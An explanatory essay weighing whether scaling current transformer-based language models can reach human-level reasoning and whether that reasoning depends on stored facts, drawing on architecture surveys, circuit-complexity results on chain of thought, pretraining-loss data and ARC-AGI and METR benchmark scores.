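# Can scaling today's AI architectures reach human-level reasoning, and must factual knowledge be given up on the way?

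## What are the two questions, and what do their terms mean?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Most well-known ones use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces the transformer's central mechanism, attention, to 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern in a University of Montreal lab, was trying to get a neural network to translate English into French.

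Training on an enormous amount of text gives such a model two different abilities. It can state facts, such as the year of a battle, and it can work through problems that nobody had written down in exactly that form.

That raises two questions. One is whether scaling today's designs, with more parameters, more data, more reinforcement learning or longer thinking, leads to general human-level reasoning. The other is whether that reasoning depends on the stored facts, suffers from them, or could manage without them. People often run the two together, but any answer to one is compatible with any answer to the other:

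| | Reasoning needs a large store of facts | Reasoning can do without most facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Scaling suffices** | Bigger models get there, and the room they give to facts is well spent | Bigger models get there, and developers could then cut much of the bulk away |
| **Scaling does not suffice** | The field needs a new design, which will also have to learn a great deal about the world | The field needs a new design, which might be quite small |

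A small model that reasoned well but knew almost nothing would be strong evidence about the columns. It would provide little evidence about the rows, since its reasoning might have stopped improving at the level of a bright teenager.

Real people fit these boxes loosely. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, a paper on how to measure artificial general intelligence, come closest to the bottom-left box. They list unreliable recall and the inability to keep learning among the remaining barriers, and they point out that questions about other people's beliefs require general knowledge as well as reasoning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy belongs in the right-hand column because he proposed a "cognitive core", a model that keeps problem-solving methods but is stripped of most facts. His proposal fits either row. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from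 the Chinese lab DeepSeek-AI, sets out a plan to keep scaling architecture, pretraining and post-training together. Planning to keep scaling is a weaker position than the top row's claim that scaling will be enough, and it doesn't commit the lab to either column.

### From a prompt to an answer

Here is a physics question adapted from one that Hendrycks and colleagues use. A 2 kg block slides in a straight line at a steady 3 m/s. What net force acts on it? The answer is zero, but multiplying the two numbers gives the tempting wrong answer of 6.

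The software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. That list has 201,216 entries for ERNIE 5.5 Flash, a model released in November 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts.

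Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes three new ones: a query (what this position is looking for), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (what it passes on). For token *i*, the layer compares its query with the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all tokens up to *i*

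Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector. The output for token *i* is the average of the values, using those weights. In the example, this lets the word "steady" affect the vector at the end of the question, where the answer starts.

The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. In *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a common hypothesis that attention retrieves information from the text at hand, while the feed-forward parts contain information stored in the weights during training. If so, the link between steady motion and zero acceleration would come mainly from the feed-forward parts. They add that this division has exceptions.

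After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token on the list. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

The depth of this stack is fixed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and every token it generates goes through all of them, however hard the question is. (Most prompt tokens skip much of the work in the upper 20 layers.) A hard question therefore gets no more computation per token than an easy one, so the model can only apply more computation to it by using more tokens.

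A model's weights come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For the last word of the textbook sentence "force equals mass times acceleration", a model that gave it a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 incurs 0.11. The average penalty on unseen text is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images.

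A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions, so given the block problem, it might well produce a second exercise about a block. Post-training teaches it to answer. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one way to do this. The lab first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, instruction following and other areas, each by fine-tuning on good examples and then by reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and training shifts it towards those that earn reward. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. For the later V4.1-Flash, the lab kept to this standard sequence and reports no new algorithm. It changed the data and the number and variety of practice tasks.

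In post-training, a model learns to write out a chain of thought before answering. In the block example, it might write that steady motion in a straight line means no acceleration, and that force is mass times acceleration, so the net force is zero. This takes around 25 tokens, and the model makes a new pass through its layers for each one, with all the earlier working available. Writing out the steps therefore gets around at least some of the limit set by fixed depth.

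The working has to fit in the context window, the text that the model can read at once. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has room for a million tokens, but Zhang and colleagues cite repeated findings that models make poor use of material in the middle of very long texts. In ordinary use the weights do not change, so the model loses the window's contents once the window is cleared. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories and regard huge context windows as a workaround.

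### What "current architecture" covers

Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (last updated in April 2026), finds GPT-2 from 2019 strikingly similar in structure to the leading open models of 2024 and 2025. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, remembers the early Llama models as a clean stack of repeated modules and finds their successors far messier. Both are right, because the overall structure has stayed the same while alternatives now exist for nearly every component.

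The biggest substitution is the mixture of experts, which replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, the "experts", and adds a router that sends each token to only a few of them. In Mistral Large 4, the router picks 4 of 128 experts for each token and one shared expert always runs, so about 52 billion of the model's trillion parameters are active at a time (Gölge, 2026, *Machine Learns*). DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, or 3%. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture-of-experts transformer.

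This matters for the question about facts because, in an older design, extra room for knowledge meant extra computation on every token. With a mixture of experts, a lab can add that room without slowing the model much. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash further weakens the link between knowledge and computation with a module called Engram, a memory of 196 billion parameters alongside the main network's 552 billion. The model uses only a small part of this memory at any moment.

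The other visible change is to attention. Full attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. Some labs keep attention and compress what it looks through. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed. Others replace most attention layers with "linear" ones, which keep a running summary of fixed size and update it as each token arrives. A model derived from Qwen3.8-27B, with the same 64-layer layout, uses full attention in 16 layers and a linear type called DeltaNet in 48. A summary of fixed size must lose detail as the text grows, which is a good reason to keep some full-attention layers.

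How far has this gone? Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the designs across 138 entries in his gallery. Twenty-three combine attention with linear layers of this sort, and nine use other recurrent layers, which also carry a running state forward. Exactly one, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention at all. Yet only four still use the classic form of attention found in GPT-2 as their main mechanism. (The count is of entries, so a family with many releases weighs heavily.)

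Most of these changes save money. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in which all but one of the changed components are efficiency tweaks. The exception is a new way of connecting layers, which improves results a bit and adds about 4% to the training cost.

A sensible definition of "current architecture" is therefore fairly broad. It covers models with a deep stack of layers, at least some of which use attention, a fixed number of layers per token, next-token pretraining followed by post-training, and weights that stay fixed during use. This includes mixtures of experts and hybrids with linear layers. It excludes a model that rewrites its own weights as it works. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest something similar, a module that continually adjusts the weights to take in new experience. Limiting the definition to the exact 2017 design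 would make the question irrelevant, since hardly anyone builds that any more, while including every neural network would mean that no failure could count against scaling.

All of these details come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so they are only indirect evidence about the strongest models, which are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro is one of the 23 hybrids in the gallery, so a transformer with some linear layers can match the scores that the best closed models reached about three months earlier. The closed labs may be using a different architecture, but one isn't needed to explain results at that level.

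### Telling reasoning from knowledge

Psychologists have used a version of this distinction since 1943, when Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid and crystallised intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes fluid intelligence as reasoning in novel situations with limited reliance on acquired knowledge. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill that come from learning and experience. In people, fluid intelligence peaks in early adulthood and then declines, while crystallised intelligence holds steady or grows for decades more.

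The analogy with humans is useful for deciding what to measure in a language model, but it is a poor guide to cause and effect. Cattell thought that people invest fluid ability in learning, so that reasoning helps to build knowledge. A language model starts with text, and any reasoning ability it has comes from training on that text.

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the psychologists' scheme into a scorecard for AI. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's work and underlies most modern intelligence tests, and gave each a tenth of the total score. These include general knowledge and on-the-spot reasoning, which covers novel problems that learned habits and scripts cannot solve by themselves. GPT-4 (2023) scored 8 out of 10 on knowledge and 0 on reasoning, while GPT-5 (2025) scored 9 and 7. GPT-5 lost its three reasoning points on inferring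 rules from examples and from feedback.

One score rose sharply while the other barely moved, which suggests that they measure different things. I would not conclude much more than that, because the knowledge score had almost no room to rise. The test covers facts a well-educated person would have come across, and GPT-4 could already answer most of the questions, so a model could learn millions of obscure facts without scoring higher.

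For testing, factual knowledge needs a narrower definition. Zhang and colleagues define it as facts or relations that a model can reproduce consistently and that someone can verify. A closed-book exam can test this, with no search or documents and with each fact asked in several wordings so that one lucky phrasing does not count. The natural test of reasoning, by contrast, supplies every fact needed to solve a new problem and checks whether the model can get from those facts to the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise rewording questions or swapping in similar ones, since the originals may have been in the model's training data.

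Most real tasks require both knowledge and reasoning, as the sliding block question shows. Their paper lists the original question under physics, as a test of general knowledge. But a model can know Newton's second law perfectly and still answer 6 if it fails to see that steady motion means zero acceleration. Printing the law above the question separates this failure from not knowing the law. If the model then answers correctly, it was missing the fact, and if it still answers 6, it was missing the reasoning step.

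Methods are hard to classify because a model learns them, as it learns how to set up a proof by contradiction, but they are not claims about the world that anyone could look up and verify. Zhang and colleagues class them as ability rather than knowledge. If methods counted as knowledge, reasoning would obviously require knowledge, so the second question is interesting only when it is limited to facts.

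Even on the narrow definition, reasoning and factual knowledge can vary separately in practice. *DeepSeek-V4* compares the lab's large model with a smaller one, V4-Flash, which does worse on knowledge tests but reaches comparable results on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget. V4-Flash still has 284 billion parameters, though, so the comparison is between a model with a great deal of factual knowledge and one with somewhat less.

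### Three meanings of "human-level"

Human-level reasoning can mean reasoning at the level of an average person, an expert in one field, or the best experts in all fields. These levels are far apart, and a model need not reach them in that order. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the AI of 2025 was narrower overall than well-educated people but far smarter on some specific tasks.

Their own standard, the "well-educated adult", is somewhat above the average person. Full marks would take more than a college degree, because they require high proficiency in every ability tested. But they deliberately set the standard below the pooled knowledge of all educated people. No human matches the best experts in all fields, and a system that did would be close to what they call superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.

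The choice of standard also affects how much facts matter. An average person can solve a new puzzle with everyday knowledge, but an expert reasons from facts that most people have never heard of. Consistent with this, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model performs about as well as closed frontier models on standard tests of agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) but trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

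## Is there reasoning that no transformer can do, however large?

A transformer that must answer in a single pass cannot solve some problems once the input is long enough, and adding parameters only increases the length at which it fails. This limit mostly disappears if the transformer can write out its working and read it back. With enough steps, it can then in principle carry out any procedure that an ordinary computer can finish in a reasonable time.

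Both answers come from circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that classifies problems by the circuits needed to solve them. The proofs hold regardless of what a model's weights store, so they bear on the scaling question but not on whether reasoning needs factual knowledge.

### What one pass can compute

A circuit is a network of simple gates that turns a string of bits into an answer. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is roughly the number of stages it needs when all the gates in a stage work at once. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a depth that stays the same as the input gets longer and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) *k* of its inputs are 1, so these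 circuits can take a majority vote among a million bits in one stage.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that each number inside the model has on the order of log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, enough to identify any position in the text. Real models are more restricted, since their numbers have a fixed length, such as 16 or 32 bits.

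A transformer layer does additions, multiplications and weighted averages, all of which threshold circuits can do at a fixed depth. A model with 400 layers corresponds to a deeper circuit than one with 40, but neither circuit's depth depends on the length of the input. Making the layers wider only adds gates.

Several familiar problems are then out of reach at large sizes: solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula (satisfiability), and planning a sequence of actions towards a goal. The result for linear equations depends on the unproved conjecture that TC0 is smaller than P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the result for satisfiability on the unproved conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NP, the problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. The result for planning in its most general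 form needs no conjecture, because such planning can take far more memory than evaluating a TC0 circuit, and theorists proved decades ago that this much extra memory lets a computer solve more problems.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Put five cups, A to E, in a row and follow a list of swaps. What is the final order?

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
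| Swap positions 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| Swap positions 4 and 5 | B D C E A |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C D B E A |

The order of the instructions matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns ABC into BCA, while doing the same swaps in reverse gives CAB. The model therefore can't just count how often each swap occurs, which threshold gates are good at. It can still track four cups, because any rearrangement of four objects breaks down into a few stages of counting in twos and threes. Five is the smallest number of objects for which that fails. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that, under a standard conjecture, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the tracking problems that break down this way.

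There is still a quicker method than going through the list one swap at a time. The first round combines swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and so on. Later rounds combine the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so each combination is a lookup in a table of 14,400 entries. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

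The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed. A model with room for 20 rounds could track a million swaps this way but would fail at two million. No known method works with a fixed number of rounds, and none exists if the conjecture TC0 ≠ NC1 is true. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length. Tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if one transformer could do it in a single pass at every length, the two classes would be equal.

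Writing down the order after each swap removes the difficulty. For each new line, the model has to find the last order it wrote and the next swap on the list, then exchange two letters. This job is small and is the same for every swap, so a fixed number of layers is enough. The right-hand column of the table shows such a chain of thought.

### Are the conjectures still open?

No one had proved that TC0 ≠ NC1 as of early December 2026, although other open problems had been solved that year. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, from November, still treats TC0 ≠ NC1 as an assumption.

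AI has produced proofs of related results. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns circuits built from addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, ranks it as the field's most important result of the year so far. But algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and Fortnow finds no technique in the proof for separating the traditional classes. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that OpenAI broke a four-decade-old barrier for circuits without threshold gates, but that result covers circuits only three layers deep and is still far from TC0.

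The conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 could also turn out to be false. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption since 1999 about how slow any algorithm for satisfiability must be. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that many other hardness results depended on it. If TC0 ≠ NC1 were also refuted, the limit on the five cups would disappear, but the one on general planning would remain.

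Theorists disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote after the November results that one now felt close. Fortnow does not expect to live to see one, and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) compares setting language models on the problem to cavemen trying to reach the moon. For transformers, a proof would settle the satisfiability case, because TC0 lies inside P, but it would leave the cups case undecided, because NC1 also lies inside P.

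### How chain of thought raises the limit

The 2022 theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output, as its authors pointed out. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out what such a model can do, and found that it depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length *n*:

| Steps of working | What the model can compute | Example |
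|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Order of four cups after *n* swaps |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more | No known problem that benefits |
| About *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do | Order of five cups after *n* swaps |
| About *n*² | Some searches through a network | Whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P | Systems of linear equations |

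The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each step of working records one move of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it went. The transformer never writes out the whole tape. When it needs the contents of a cell, it adds up the past moves to find its position and uses attention to look up the last symbol written there. In this way, *t* steps of working reproduce *t* steps of computation. (The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to how each layer rescales its inputs.)

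A transformer that takes *t* steps of working on an input of length *n* also cannot solve any problem that would take a Turing machine more than about *t*² + *n*² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. A chain of thought therefore greatly extends what a transformer can do only if the chain is long, however large the model.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar result using circuits. With *T* steps of chain of thought, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can. Without chain of thought, the model's depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence, and *T* steps raise that limit to *T*. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on serial tasks, especially in models with few layers.

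The gain comes from reading back intermediate results, not from the extra tokens alone. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) studies blank tokens, which give a model more positions to compute in but carry no results forward. With these, a transformer can compute everything in TC0. The blank tokens in effect make it wider but no deeper, so a model that filled its scratchpad with dots would still fail to track the cups on a long enough list.

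### Running the same layers again

A transformer can also gain depth by looping, which means repeatedly feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block. Running six layers eight times does as much computation as running 48 layers once, with only the parameters of six. Since storing facts takes parameters, the extra loops should help reasoning more than recall.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) points out that ordinary chain of thought is a kind of loop, in which the whole model runs repeatedly and adds one token each time. A looped model instead updates the vectors at many positions on every run. These vectors are "latent thoughts", intermediate results that never become text. The paper proves that such a model can, in theory, simulate chain of thought by blocking updates at all but the next position on each run.

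That simulation shows that looping is at least as flexible as a chain of thought, but it doesn't use looping's main advantage, the ability to change many positions at once. In the cups example, a looped model could complete one round of the tournament every run or every few runs, so it could handle a million swaps in about 20 rounds, while a chain of thought that writes down every order needs a million steps.

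However, a model that loops a fixed number of times is still limited to TC0. The number of loops has to increase with the length of the problem, so the model needs some way to determine when to stop. The intermediate steps are also hidden, so a reader can't find the one that went wrong, as they could in a written list of orders.

### From the theorems to forecasts

It is tempting to go from "transformers are stuck in TC0" to "scaling will not reach human-level reasoning". The inference fails in several places.

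The theorems concern exact answers on every input as the length grows without limit. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* notes that a transformer might easily solve the same problems on short inputs. For the cups, the tournament gives a rough estimate of how long the input can be. If two layers could carry out each round, a 40-layer model could handle a million swaps, more than fit in a context window of a million tokens. So the theorem probably isn't what limits today's models on this task.

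The hard cases may also be rare. Fortnow argues that even if P ≠ NP, neural networks and specialised solvers could still do well on the instances people care about. Human-level reasoning does not require solving every instance of satisfiability. A person shown 1,000 swaps and asked for an instant answer would also fail, and would need to work through them on paper.

The theorems concern whether any setting of the weights solves a problem, but training may not find such a setting. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with what trained models could do. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. One task was parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Parity is in TC0, so some transformer should be able to do it,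 yet the small transformers trained in the study could not even fit their training examples. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this failure to training rather than to any limit on what the architecture can express.

Some pessimistic predictions also failed. Theories that assume each attention head looks at a single token imply that majority votes are hard for transformers, but trained transformers learned them and handled longer inputs than they were trained on. Large pretrained models also behaved differently from small ones trained on a single task. We therefore can't reliably predict success or failure from a theory of the architecture alone.

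Transformers show the same gap between what they can do in principle and what they learn when the task involves swapping. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trained transformers with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 updates, which mixed swaps with new values. The models never fully mastered swapping even at those lengths, although 256 updates need only eight rounds of the tournament.

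The same work tested four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All did well when each update overwrote a value, but when updates swapped values or added to them, accuracy fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. How much this counts against the models depends on how much working they wrote out. Few would expect a model to have learned to do this task by answering at once. But if a model writes out every state, its method works at any length, so it must be making slips in individual steps. Even rare slips add up. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish a 1,000-step list without error about 37% of the time, and a 5,000-step list less than 1% of the time.

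Then there is the question of which system the forecast is about. A model that can run code could write a ten-line program for the cups and let the computer keep track. The transformer inside still can't do it in one pass, but this hardly matters to anyone who wants the answer. (Whether such help should count is part of the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.)

### What remains of the structural argument

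People who still see a structural limit can argue from the cost of training instead of claiming impossibility. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* presents this argument as speculative. Labs can train transformers on trillions of tokens because the hardware processes all the tokens of a text at once, but this parallelism also makes each pass shallow. Any equally parallel architecture should have similar limits, so the property that makes scaling affordable may also restrict what scaling can produce.

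Chain of thought only partly overcomes this limit. It regains depth by running one pass per token in sequence, which gives up parallelism, and Merrill and Sabharwal thought that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps was likely to be intractable in practice. Training has a related problem, because most text leaves out the intermediate steps. A model therefore has to learn much of how to work through problems by reinforcement learning, generating each attempt token by token. On this view, scaling continues to help, but long serial reasoning becomes unreliable and requires a lot of compute well before it becomes impossible.

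The results on swaps fit this argument, but the tradeoff looks less strict than it did in 2022. The DeltaNet layers in many current hybrids carry a running state and still train in parallel. With one change to the range of values allowed in their updates, they can express the five-cup problem at any length. When trained directly on swaps, networks with these layers learned the task and could still do it at up to roughly ten times the training length. Ordinary pretraining did not produce the same skill in Olmo-3-Hybrid, a hybrid of this kind with 7 billion parameters, which performed at chance on swaps at every length tested.

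## How far has scaling taken reasoning so far?

Theory allows for a great deal of reasoning, and real models have clearly kept getting better at it. OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of a set of unfamiliar puzzles in May 2025, and the company's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 95.8% in November 2026. That same month, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

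It is harder to tell how much of the progress came from scaling, because the labs increased compute and changed their methods at the same time, and for years they published little about either. In November and December 2026, first OpenAI and then Anthropic released previously private measurements, which allow a rough estimate.

### Better prediction, measured on code

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats this number as the best single guide to progress. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and major results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76.

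To turn these figures into probabilities, one has to know which logarithm OpenAI used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them to be natural logarithms. OpenAI equates its measure with cross-entropy loss, which researchers usually compute the same way, so this reading is probably right. GPT-3.5 then gave the correct next token an average probability of *e*⁻⁰·⁹⁹, or 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. (With base-2 logarithms, the figures would be 50% and 59%.)

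The gain of ten percentage points over four years is an average per token, so it compounds over a passage. Over 100 tokens, the later model gives the actual text a probability about a million times higher. The average is also geometric, so a few hard tokens can dominate it. A model that gave 99% to nine tokens out of ten and 1 in 14 to the tenth would also score 0.76. Much of the remaining loss may therefore come from the few places where a programmer made a choice that is hard to foresee without understanding the program.

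Pachocki starts from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor. A compression program can use log₂(1/*p*) bits for a token with probability *p*, so likely tokens get shorter codes. Reducing the average from 0.99 to 0.76 bits per unit of text shrinks the compressed text by 23%. He argues that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training better compressors on very large amounts of data. On this view, reinforcement learning draws out abilities that pretraining has already made possible.

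OpenAI's numbers fit this only in part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues showed that reasoning improved greatly in those years. Pachocki could plausibly reply that reinforcement learning still needed a good base model, but then loss alone isn't enough to tell how much reasoning a lab has got out of that model.

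The test text also limits what the record can show. It is code from OpenAI's own codebase, and a model could get better at predicting it without learning any new dates or place names. Code is still a reasonable choice, since Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that open-weight models' scores on code, web text and miscellaneous data correlated strongly. But even web text doesn't directly test factual knowledge, because a model can predict much of it from grammar, style and context. The fall in loss is therefore evidence about scaling, but it provides very little evidence about how many facts a reasoner needs.

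### The sharp fall of 2026

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

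The exact ratio is uncertain because the data cover only 13 models, and only a few of them came after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Under ordinary scaling, progress should have slowed. In a standard scaling law, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as a power of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of what is left, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. A steeper fall means that OpenAI's compute grew much faster than before, that its methods improved, or that the measurement changed.

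A measurement artefact is the least likely of these explanations. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, suspects one. It could arise if newer models train more heavily on code, but Ivanov's comparison of code with other text counts against that. Mowshowitz doubts there is an artefact but notes that OpenAI describes its held-out sample as small. The figures also may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

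A steep fall in loss may mostly reflect OpenAI catching up after problems with pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used its existing compute, loss would fall steeply for a while. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but doesn't claim to have proved it.

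Anthropic's figures give some support to the idea of catching up after a stall. Its loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change in trend is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. But if Anthropic sped up without having stalled, catching up can't fully explain the faster declines. Each lab uses its own test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

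The other possible explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

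*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of notes that its author was still updating in late 2026, suggests a rival explanation, that progress sped up as one lab after the other adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Reinforcement learning would explain both doublings, while AI assistance could explain only the later one, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to help much.

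### What the models can now do

Lower loss matters little unless it helps models solve more problems. The ARC-AGI tests are useful here because the solver has to work out each puzzle's rules, so memorised facts should help less than on an ordinary exam. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few grids before and after a change, then has to apply the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in small interactive environments.

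| Measure | Earlier result | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1% (frontier models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2); 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | No earlier result | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| METR time horizon | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours (public models) |

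*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) give the early scores, and *ARC-AGI-3* also reports that people could solve every environment. The later scores come from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, both from November 2026. Changing the set-up raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by almost 30 points without further training. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than Astra when the two were compared on equal terms.

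METR measures the length of a task by how long skilled people need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* describes a revision before the 2026 paper that lowered it to about 3.5 months for recent models.

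The trend is more reliable than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time might also be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

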